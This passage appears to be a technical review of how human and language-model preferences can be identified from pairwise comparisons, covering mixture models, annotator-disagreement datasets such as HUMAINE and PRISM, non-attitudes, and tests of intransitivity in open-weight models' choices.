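These experiments check the mathematics under the model's own assumptions and contain no human answers. The simulations used 512 anonymous choices per question and at most 64 repeat pairs. A formal guarantee of the correct action on one such question, with 95% confidence, requires about 36,000 anonymous choices, 9,100 repeat pairs and 570 answers given with the option to abstain. This is a worst-case bound, so less data would often be enough.

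### How strongly people disagree

τ describes differences in how people choose, but a developer may also want to know how much they value each answer. With a single annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons are enough to recover the differences in reward. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, show that standard reward training does this, and warn that it may fail with annotators who have diverse viewpoints.

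Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't always reveal even which of two answers has the higher average reward. For example, suppose 30% of people prefer A by 4 points and choose it 98% of the time, while the other 70% prefer B by 0.88 points and choose A 29% of the time. Overall, A wins half its comparisons, although its average reward is 0.58 points higher than B's. Swapping A and B gives a second population that also splits evenly, but in which B has the higher average reward. No method can distinguish the two populations using only anonymous choices between A and B.

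They also prove that, without information about the annotators, no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of reward differences across users. An M-estimator chooses the values with the lowest average error over the data, as most standard training methods do. A consistent estimate gets arbitrarily close to the true value as the data grow.

The remedy again is to link answers from the same person. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of comparisons by one annotator, where the two comparisons can involve different prompts. The model learns how likely a person is to make both choices, and can then predict how often someone asked the same question twice would choose the same answer. Nobody has to be asked twice, but the method relies on the model's predictions for questions that nobody repeated.

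The variance formula they derive from these predictions is an approximation that understates strong disagreement because it treats the relationship between rewards and choices as linear. In the 90–10 example, the two groups' reward differences are about 2.2 and −2.2, with a variance of 4.8, but the formula would give only 2.56 even with perfect predictions.

An imperfect estimate of variance can still help. Shirali and colleagues simulated three equally common types of user, whose favourite answers were at positions −10, 0 and 10 on a circle of 40 possible answers. The average reward was highest near −10 and 10, but standard direct preference optimization favoured answers near 0. Adding a correction based on the estimated variance made training favour answers near −10 and 10 instead.

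A developer who knows every annotator's type can do better. Suppose one annotator of each type labels every comparison in the earlier example about summary length, where pooling put medium summaries narrowly ahead of short ones. Between medium and short, all three annotators choose medium 2.5% of the time and short 6.9% of the time, so short wins 73% of the unanimous votes. The odds in a unanimous vote depend on the sum of the three types' reward differences, so the developer can recover the average difference by dividing that sum by three.

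However, this method discards the 91% of comparisons on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this waste is unavoidable for methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons and converge to the policy with the best average reward. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results uses all the data but takes more compute.

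### Recovering whole orderings

So far, the analysis has mostly treated each pair of answers on its own. Comparisons among many items contain more information, provided that people's choices on different pairs are related. Consider two populations that both rank A and B above C and D:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the annotators | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D | A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C |
| The other half | B ≻ A ≻ D ≻ C | B ≻ A ≻ C ≻ D |

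If people always follow their rankings, pooled comparisons are identical in the two populations. A and B split evenly, C and D split evenly, and A and B each beat C and D every time.

The populations become distinguishable if people follow the Bradley–Terry model instead, because how often A beats C then depends on which preferences go together. Suppose each annotator scores the four options 6, 4, 2 and 0, from best to worst. In population 1, everyone scores A four points above C, so A beats C 98% of the time. In population 2, half score A six points above C and the other half only two, so A beats C 94% of the time.

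Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, study a mixture of two Bradley–Terry score lists, in which each comparison follows one list or the other with a fixed probability. They prove that with at least five items, the mixture is almost always identifiable, meaning that the pooled win rates determine both lists and the probability of following each, apart from swapping the names of the two lists.

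Counting the unknowns helps explain why five items are needed. Each of the two lists has one fewer free score than there are items, because adding a constant to every score in a list leaves the win rates unchanged. The mixture's unknown share adds one more unknown. Four items therefore give six win rates for seven unknowns, while five items give ten win rates for nine unknowns. Having enough win rates doesn't guarantee a single solution, because the equations are not linear. Zhang and colleagues use algebraic geometry to show that if one suitable example has no alternative solution, almost no other case has one either. They then check such an example by computer.

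There are exceptions, such as two equally common types with exactly opposite scores, whose pooled choices always split evenly. Scores drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of producing an exception. But the proof assumes that the win rates are known exactly, and real data can come close enough to an exception to make populations hard to tell apart. If we double all the scores in the four-item example, A beats C 99.97% of the time in population 1 and 99.1% in population 2, so a developer would need many comparisons to see the difference.

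This result is consistent with the impossibility of interpreting a 50–50 split on one question. Saravanan and colleagues do not constrain how a person's answers to different questions relate. They prove that any permitted values of μ, τ and α on one question can occur with any permitted values on the others. The Bradley–Terry mixture adds the assumption that each list of scores governs choices on every pair, which makes the comparison of A with C informative about the other pairs.

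The data can partly test the assumption. With 50 items there are 1,225 win rates and only 99 unknowns, so a mixture of two lists could easily fail to fit. A good fit is weaker evidence than a poor one, because a different kind of model might fit equally well.

Even if the mixture is correct, pooled comparisons do not show whether the two lists belong to different people. Each annotator might always use one list, or everyone might switch between the two from one comparison to the next. The win rates are the same in both cases, but only the first involves persistent disagreement. For the same reason, researchers can fit such a mixture to the choices of a single language model.

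### Linking comparisons by the same person

Researchers can find out which preferences the same people hold, without relying on scores, by asking each person more than one question. Anyone who chooses A over B also chooses C over D in population 1, but D over C in population 2. Two comparisons from each annotator are therefore enough to tell the populations apart.

Mao and Wu (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, work out how many linked comparisons are necessary in general. If a population contains k orderings and people follow them without error, groups of ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 1 comparisons (with log₂ k rounded down) are always sufficient, and smaller groups are not. Two comparisons per person are enough if there are two or three orderings, three are enough if there are four to seven, and four are enough if there are eight to fifteen. For two orderings of 50 items, their method needs at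 most 2,449 different groups of two comparisons, but it also requires the frequency of each combination of answers, so several people would have to answer each group.

Asking people to rank three items also links comparisons, but this isn't always enough. The two populations above produce the same rankings of every set of three. For example, half of each population ranks A, B and C in that order, and the other half ranks them B, A, C. Bradley–Terry scores make the task easier here too. Zhang and colleagues show that, with two types and at least four items, people's favourites from sets of three almost always determine both types' scores.

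*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* and Saravanan and colleagues both describe a related result by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025). When annotators belong to hidden groups with different preferences, pairwise choices are generally not enough to identify the groups, but three-way feedback or rankings can be.

This result is compatible with the positive one for pairwise choices because the two depend on different standards and assumptions. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes strict identifiability, which requires a unique solution for every possible mixture, from generic identifiability, which allows rare exceptions. Zhang and colleagues prove only generic identifiability, and only for exactly two types, so a developer who doesn't know how many types there are can't rely on their theorem.

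With enough comparisons from each person, researchers don't need to sort people into types. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) describe each item by a list of numerical features and give each person their own ideal point, the combination of features they would like best. People prefer items closer to their ideal point, and distance is measured the same way for everyone.

When people share this measure of distance, each of them needs to make far fewer comparisons. With ten features, one person working alone would need at least 65, with 10 to locate their ideal point and 55 to learn the measure. If 55 people split the second task, each needs only 11, though the group would need at least 66 items to compare. These minimums assume that each comparison reveals exactly how much closer one item is than the other to the person's ideal point. An ordinary choice reveals only which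 item is closer, and it may contain errors. The paper therefore analyses noisy choices separately, and it also tests the method on people's colour preferences.

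## How much people differ in their preferences about AI answers

Several datasets now record who made each comparison as well as which answer the person preferred, so researchers can measure how much groups, and sometimes individuals, disagree about AI answers.

### Differences between age, ethnic and political groups

HUMAINE is a leaderboard that ranks AI models separately for different groups of people. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, who compared 28 models.

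Participants chose a topic and chatted with two unnamed models at once, sending each message to both. After at least three turns, they said which model was better, or called a tie, on four specific qualities and overall. The researchers recruited people in the US and the UK from 22 strata, or groups that each had their own sample: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. One person could belong to several strata.

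Age made the biggest difference. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall leader, did better with older participants.

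Participants called a tie in 10% of overall judgments but in 65% of judgments about "trust, ethics and safety". Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that an ordinary chat rarely tests safety. The share of ties in overall judgments also rose with age, from 9.7% among 18- to 34-year-olds to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over.

### How HUMAINE estimates a group's preferences

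A 60-year-old Republican belongs to at least two of these groups, and either could explain a particular choice. To separate such influences, HUMAINE uses a hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties. Each AI model has a general score s, plus an adjustment for every group. For a given participant, model i's lead over model j is

L = (sᵢ − sⱼ) + (gᵢ − gⱼ) / √3

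where g is the sum of a model's adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The chances that i wins, that the two tie and that j wins are in the ratio exp(L) : ν : exp(−L). The number ν is larger for qualities that produce more ties.

For example, suppose two models have the same general score and tie 10% of the time when evenly matched. The first has an adjustment of 0.2 among younger people and −0.2 among older people, and the second has no adjustment for either group. Younger people then prefer the first model by 50% to 40%, and older people prefer the second by the same margin.

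The model is hierarchical because it estimates the adjustments together with their typical size. If age groups hardly differ, the typical age adjustment is small, and the model pulls all the age adjustments towards zero. A few unusual votes therefore affect a group's ranking less than they would if the researchers ranked each group separately. For the overall ranking, the researchers weight the adjustments by each group's share of the population in census data.

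Adding the adjustments together assumes that, say, being over 55 has the same effect on Democrats as on Republicans. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using tie rates and found that it held well for age and politics in the US. For politics and ethnicity in the UK, about half the variation in tie rates between combinations of groups did not fit the additive pattern. But some of those combinations were very small, with only 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK.

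### How much of the rank shift could be chance

Model rankings differ between samples even when the groups sampled have identical preferences. Each HUMAINE stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so each model appeared in about 160. A model's win rate within one stratum therefore has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. If the true win rates of the 28 models were evenly spaced from 35% to 65%, neighbouring models would be about one point apart, and sampling error alone would move a model 2.5 to 3 places on average. If the true rates ran from 25% to 75%, the average shift would be a little under two places.

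This rough calculation uses raw win rates, and the hierarchical model removes some of the noise. But Petrova and colleagues do not say how large a shift their method would produce if the groups all agreed. They could estimate this by shuffling the age labels among participants, fitting the model again and measuring how far the ranks still move.

Some evidence suggests that the age effect is real. Magistral Medium falls with age in both countries. Rank shifts across ethnic and political strata were also only about half as large as those across age strata, though the samples were of similar size. This comparison isn't conclusive, because when estimated age differences are large, the statistical model shrinks the age adjustments less, which leaves more noise in them. Shifts of a few places are least meaningful in the lower part of the table, where many language models are statistically indistinguishable.

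All three authors work for Prolific, which recruits research participants and supplied the ones in this study. Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment changes the results. Newer models have also overtaken the ones that ranked highest in the study, so the results do not establish that age divides opinion about current models to the same extent.

### When groups prefer opposite models

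In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely two groups are to prefer opposite models in each pair, drawing the groups at random in proportion to their number of votes. A shift in rank does not show whether two groups would choose differently between a given pair. The calculation is part of their case for replacing a single ranking with a set of winning models.

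They applied this to 37,109 LMArena votes from 2025, grouped by the four most common prompt languages: English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. The data contain no other information about the voters. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, the reversal rate was between 42% and 47%.

These rates are close to the maximum. The published figures match a calculation that counts drawing the same group twice as agreement, so the rate can't exceed 50% when the groups form two camps. For example, English-language voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the other three groups preferred Gemini. English accounted for 54 of the 86 comparisons (63%), so the reversal rate is 2 × 0.63 × 0.37 = 47%. The rate depends on the sizes of the two camps, not on how strongly they disagree.

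The counts are also very small. In this example, the Chinese preference for Gemini comes from five comparisons, the Russian one from ten and the Polish one from 17. If opinion in all four groups were evenly split and chance decided each majority, at least one group would still differ from the others 88% of the time. These five pairs are also the most extreme of the 253 that 23 models can form. Even a real reversal might not reflect a difference in taste, because people writing in different languages ask different questions, and a model may write better Polish than its rival.

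Khalaf and colleagues also report substantial disagreement between ethnic groups and between political groups in the HUMAINE data. Their analysis covers 15 models, which form 105 pairs, and the smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes, or about 13 per pair. If 55% of that group preferred one model, the other would still win a majority of 13 votes 36% of the time. Many of the disagreements involving small groups could therefore be due to chance.

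### What different datasets can detect

The earlier question about South Africa's president comes from PRISM, an early attempt to link people's judgments of AI answers to detailed information about those people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries in late 2023, including samples meant to represent the UK and US populations. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then held up to six conversations, some on any topic and others on their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

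In the survey, most people agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100 for the importance of these qualities. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. People's importance ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a model.

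Some groups raised certain topics more often than others, but people of varied backgrounds raised each topic. Participants wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two people's ratings may reflect different questions as well as different preferences.

Even when everyone judges the same answers, those answers may leave out the options people disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Three answers were written to differ in values, for instance one religious, one secular and one balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer.

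The researchers placed people on two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. They also scored 21 language models on the same prompts. In English, almost all the models scored on the secular side of the first scale and the self-expressive side of the second. Only 41% of people scored as at least as secular and as self-expressive as the lowest-scoring models.

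If developers collect comparisons by sampling several answers from one model, most people with traditional preferences never get to express them. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model to write four answers representing "diverse values", this rose to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

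Anthropic's older dataset of helpful and harmless answers had a much smaller pool, of about 115 crowd workers according to Imai and colleagues, and gives no information about who made each comparison. The datasets also differ in how much they contain from each person:

| Dataset | People | Judgments per person | Information about each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | About 115 | Not linked | None |
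| PRISM | 1,500 | About 18 exchanges | Detailed survey |
| Community Alignment | 3,196 | About 73 comparisons | Demographics |
| LMArena votes, 2025 | Anonymous | Not linked | Prompt language only |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | About 1 comparison | Age, ethnicity, politics, country |

HUMAINE's large sample is good for comparing group averages, but each person made only about one comparison, so researchers can learn almost nothing from it about whether individuals have lasting preferences. Community Alignment has fewer people but far more judgments from each. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of AI answers, so researchers can also see how much people disagree about the same set.

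### Differences within groups

Two groups can have opposite majorities even when most of the disagreement is within each group. Suppose 60% of younger people and 40% of older people choose answer A over B, and the two groups are the same size. If everyone holds a firm view, age explains only 4% of the variation in preferences. With A scored as +1 and B as −1, as before, the variance between the group averages (+0.2 and −0.2) is 0.04, while the variance across individuals is 1.

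The same percentages could also arise if every younger person chose A 60% of the time and every older person chose it 40% of the time. Age would then explain all the lasting differences between people, and the remaining variation would be noise. One answer per person isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Direct estimates of how much demographics explain are hard to find. HUMAINE can't be used to make one because its statistical model has no term for the individual, so anything that age, ethnicity and politics don't explain counts as randomness.

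*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) warns that even when an attribute strongly predicts people's labels, its broad categories may combine subgroups that tend to label in opposing ways. A model told to answer as a typical member of such a category can't represent both subgroups.

Zhang and colleagues found that people's values varied widely within all five countries. Most scores clustered around "balanced", but each country had many people in every corner of the chart. Some of this spread is probably noise, because each participant saw only about 14 relevant prompts, or roughly seven per scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone picking at random among the three written answers would have an expected score of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15 over seven prompts. People choosing at random would therefore also form a single cluster around the middle, with some people in every corner.

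A stronger test would check whether a person's choices on half the prompts predict their choices on the other half. Chance may also exaggerate the contrast between people and models, because each model's score averages over all the prompts. Chance does not explain why the models lean the same way.

People may also appear to disagree because they have to pick one answer when they would accept several. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers won majority approval. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

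The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers. They approved 65% of the answers they saw. If they had approved answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers that a majority approved. The study shows that choosing one winner per prompt hides widespread acceptance of other answers, but this statistic is not evidence that acceptance follows cultural lines.

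### Answers that express no stable preference

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to argue that developers should check whether annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine their preferences. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question's wording brings to mind.

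Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in PRISM and found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had responded to very similar prompts. In 136 pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives 55%, but it uses 43,933 pairs. That larger pool may include different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

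The smaller pool has the same problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers, and in 44 of those 65, both answers came from the same model. The researchers examined these 44 cases individually. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

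Even these cases may not show opinions changing over time. After the opening message, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model together, so some of the 44 cases may be identical answers shown on the same screen. In four of the seven examples the researchers tabulated, one score is exactly 50, which could happen if someone rated one copy and left the other near the middle. The researchers also selected only inconsistent cases, so their classification can't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

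Their second test, which avoids the problem of duplicates, uses three pairs of prompts they found in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts in each pair made essentially the same request in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

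The result depends on whether the requests were equivalent, and one researcher made that judgment. The average ratings of the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so participants as a group may have seen a difference in meaning. For four other pairs, the researcher decided in advance which prompt was more harmful, and only 8% of responses contradicted that ordering by more than 15 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether unsteady annotators affect the overall verdict. They measured steadiness by comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied in random selections. The steadier half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. With samples of five annotators, drawing only from the steadier half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less steady half changed it on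 11.

This measure may make discerning annotators look inconsistent. A theme can contain both mild and serious requests, and an annotator who carefully distinguishes them will give more varied ratings than one who rates them all as very harmful. That might partly explain why the "steadier" annotators were stricter.

On the same measure, most annotators were more consistent than chance, which is evidence that many had real views. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency between annotators, so a developer could not use these traits to screen out inconsistent ones. This leaves open how well the traits predict what people prefer.

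The same data can contain both non-attitudes and stable group differences. If everyone answered at random, age groups would differ only through sampling error. When only some answers are random, they make real differences look smaller. For example, if 30% of a group's answers are coin flips and 70% of the rest favour A, A wins only 64% of the time. Random answers therefore can't account for a group difference larger than sampling error, although stable habits, such as favouring longer replies, could.

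Developers would need to repeat some items to find out how much of the disagreement is noise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with each repeat coming at least 20 items after the original. In their example, a $5,000 project with 10,000 annotations would need 500 more annotations, costing $250.

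## Splitting one model's choices into several orderings

A language model given the same comparison many times may sometimes choose A and sometimes B. It might have one ordering and apply it imperfectly, as Mazeika and colleagues assume. It might switch between several orderings that are each consistent, as Chawla and colleagues propose. Or its choices might depend so heavily on a question's wording and layout that they reveal no stable preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) provides evidence for this last view.

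### Collecting the choices

Chawla and colleagues studied seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each model did the four tasks described earlier, on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and half-lives. The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about what a self-driving car should do when a collision is unavoidable. Each item here is a type of person, such as a male executive or an old woman, sometimes with a signal showing whether they are crossing legally.

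The four wordings differ in whether they give the model a role, such as a professional comedian, and in which of two instructions they use. For jokes, the instructions are "Select the funnier one" and "Determine which joke is funnier". With two presentation orders, this makes eight conditions, and the researchers queried each model equally often in all of them. Some models reason before answering, but the researchers used only the final choice and discarded any output that didn't name one of the two options.

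### Testing for a single ordering

Suppose a model has one score for each item, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more often it chooses the higher-scoring item. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the largest of the three. A should therefore beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity (SST). *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) compares it with two weaker conditions. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, weak transitivity requires A to beat C more than 50% of the time, moderate transitivity more than 60%, and strong transitivity more than 80%.

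To measure violations, Chawla and colleagues rank the items by Borda count and examine every group of three. For items i, j and k, from highest to lowest, the shortfall is

max(pᵢⱼ, pⱼₖ) − pᵢₖ, or 0 if this is negative

where pᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons with j that i won. The SST deficit is the average shortfall across all groups of three, of which 50 items have 19,600. In the first section's consistent data, A beat B and B beat C 75% of the time, and A beat C 90% of the time, so the shortfall is 0. In the cyclic data, A beat C only 40% of the time, and the shortfall is 0.35.

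Chance alone produces a positive deficit, because a shortfall in one group raises the average while a surplus in another doesn't lower it. The researchers therefore estimate how large the deficit would be under a single ordering:

1. They fit a curve that predicts an item's chance of winning from its lead in Borda count. The curve can have any shape, as long as it gives 50% for a lead of zero and never falls as the lead grows.
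2. They use the curve to simulate as many comparisons of each pair as the model really made, and calculate the deficit.
3. They repeat the simulation 1,000 times and count how often the simulated deficit is at least as large as the real one.

For nearly every combination of model and task, the observed deficit was too large to be plausibly due to chance. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

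The researchers then repeated the test within each of the eight conditions, so that mixing wordings could not cause the violations. They report results for 27 of the 28 combinations, omitting Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives. In all 27, the deficit in every condition was larger than in the simulations. The median excess was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities and ranged from 0.011 to 0.092 for the rest. An excess of 0.092 means win rates fell short of the SST requirement by about 9 percentage points more, on average, than chance would explain.

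### Other explanations for the violations

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain these choices, provided the noise is the same for every item. Mazeika and colleagues, however, let each item have its own amount of noise. Suppose a language model has precise estimates of the sizes of cities A and B, but a very uncertain estimate for city D. In the Thurstonian model, the three cities might have average values of 1, 0 and −2.5, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. A then beats B essentially every time, B beats D 60% of the time, and A beats D 64% of the time. SST would require A to beat D essentially every time, so the shortfall is 0.36, even though the language model has a single ordering with one uncertain item.

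A majority cycle, like the one involving the athlete, can't arise this way, because the item with the higher average value always wins the majority. But the SST deficit includes milder violations as well as cycles, so a large deficit doesn't show that cycles are common.

Testing within a single presentation order also has the drawback that a preference for the first option can create a cycle, because whichever item comes earlier in the researchers' list always appears first. For example, suppose items 1, 2 and 3 are listed in that order with scores of 0, 0.7 and 1.4, and appearing first adds 1 point. Item 1 beats item 2 57% of the time, item 2 beats item 3 57% of the time, and item 3 beats item 1 60% of the time. When the two presentation orders are pooled equally, the cycle disappears. Item 2 then beats item 1 64% of the time, item 3 beats item 2 64% of the time, and item 3 beats item 1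 76% of the time. A uniform preference for the first option therefore can't explain the main result, which uses both orders, but it could explain some of the excess in the single-order conditions.

The letters that label the options are another possible cause. In the published procedure, the researchers draw two random letters for each pair of items and keep them for all eight conditions. If a model tends to pick some letters over others, one item in each pair gets an arbitrary advantage, and repeating the questions doesn't average it out. The researchers describe a way to check for this but focus on wording and order.

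### The mixture model

In the mixture Bradley–Terry model (MBT), each comparison follows one of several score lists, or components. The model draws component k with probability πₖ, its weight. With probability αₖ, it then ignores the scores and flips a fair coin. Otherwise it follows the usual Bradley–Terry formula. Altogether,

P(i beats j) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

where θᵢₖ is item i's score in component k. For example, if the scores alone give A a 90% chance and α is 0.2, A wins 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 82% of the time within that component. Chawla and colleagues include the coin flip because language models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random.

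The researchers allow up to five components and start from a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which weights are likely. Under this prior, the first component gets a random share of the total weight, the second gets a random share of what remains, and so on, with the fifth getting whatever is left. Each random share averages 1/(1 + γ), where γ is a setting, so the first component gets 91% of the weight on average if γ is 0.1 and 67% if γ is 0.5.

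This prior favours a small number of components, more strongly when γ is smaller. Without the limit of five, the expected number of components in use after m comparisons is roughly γ × ln(1 + m/γ). One query per pair in each condition makes 9,800 comparisons, so the formula gives about 1.1 components when γ is 0.1 and 4.9 when γ is 0.5. The researchers fixed γ in advance and tried both values in tests with synthetic data.

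To summarise the weights, they calculate an effective component count:

k = exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ)

One component with all the weight gives a count of 1, two equal components give 2, and two components with weights of 90% and 10% give only 1.38. When the researchers applied MBT to people's answers to the moral dilemmas, they found components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which give exp(0.946), or about 2.58. The published figure is 2.57, and the difference probably comes from rounding and from averaging over many plausible sets of weights. The count doesn't measure how different the components are, so two nearly identical rankings contribute as much as two opposite ones.

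### How many components the models have

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
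| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

An asterisk marks a fit in which the estimation algorithm did not settle properly, so the number is less reliable.

The number of components follows no simple pattern. Gemma 4 31B has one component for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes, while Qwen 3.6 35B has about three for moral dilemmas and one for jokes.

The method finds only one component in eight of the 28 cases, yet all eight show excess intransitivity in the SST test. The median excess is 0.033 for Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas and 0.077 for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the latter being the fifth largest of the 27 published values. Something other than a mixture of a few orderings must be causing the violations in these eight cases, and it may contribute in others. Across the 27 combinations, the Spearman correlation between the excess and the component count is only about 0.2.

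The factual tasks show that components need not represent values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's components, with weights of 29% and 12%, rank it third, and the component with the most weight ranks it 41st. Qwen 2.5 14B's components disagree similarly about Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items. They suggest that models with partial knowledge of half-lives get confused in several ways, while models with almost none produce one uninformative ranking.

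The researchers interpret the moral components differently, as distinct systems of value. The method can't justify this difference in interpretation, because it uses only the choices and would produce components either way. A moral component could also reflect confusion about particular items. When components disagree mainly about one city, as with Denver, they look much like a single ordering with one uncertain item.

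The highest counts are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 on moral dilemmas and OLMo 3 7B's 4.86 on cities are close to 5, the maximum the method allows, which occurs only when all five weights are equal. These models might have more than five orderings, or their choices might have a structure that a small number of score lists can't capture. The published 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1 14B, from 4.86 to 4.91, doesn't account for this uncertainty, because it is calculated assuming the mixture model is correct.

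Some components might come from differences between the prompts. GPT-OSS 20B has counts of 2.00 for jokes and 1.99 for half-lives. If there are only two components in these cases, their weights are nearly equal. The prompts were split evenly between the two presentation orders, and half of them gave the model a role, so a model that responded differently to either could produce an even split. Fitting the mixture separately for each condition would test this, but the researchers repeated only the transitivity tests by condition.

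### Predicting new choices and recovering known components

A mixture with five score lists has more parameters than a single list, so it will usually fit the same data better. To check whether the extra components capture something real, Chawla and colleagues divided each task's pairs at random into five groups. They fitted the models to four groups and predicted the win rates in the fifth, repeating this until every group had been held out once. All comparisons of each pair stayed in the same group, so the models were tested only on pairs that had not been used to fit them.

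In most cases, MBT matched or beat both the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and a single score list with coin flips. The gains were largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives, but the researchers show them in a chart without stating their sizes. MBT had little or no advantage on jokes and cities, which the researchers attribute to choices that nearly follow one ordering. But OLMo 3 7B has an effective count of 4.86 components on cities and Gemma 4 31B has 3.12 on jokes, so MBT can find several components even in tasks where they add little to its predictions.

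Where the gains are real, they are evidence against purely arbitrary causes. A bonus from a randomly drawn letter, for instance, would not help predict the result for another pair. But the gains don't establish that several orderings are the cause, because the researchers compared MBT only with simpler Bradley–Terry models. They did not test a single ordering with different noise for each item, or a chooser who uses different criteria for different pairs. They acknowledge that noise shared between items could also look like multiple components.

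They also tested whether MBT can recover known components from synthetic data. In 720 fits, they varied the number of components, how similar the components were, and how often the simulated model flipped a coin. In their worked example, the correlation between true and estimated scores was 1.00 with one component and 0.95 with five. With five, most of the error was in the components with little weight, and the method underestimated the coin-flip rate. Recovery failed when there were many similar components or when coin flips dominated. The researchers describe recovery as faithful for up to four components, although the tests used one, two, three and five.

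The synthetic data all came from MBT, so these tests show how well the method finds components that exist, but not how often it reports several components when the choices were generated another way, such as from a single ordering with one very uncertain item.

### When two orderings look like one

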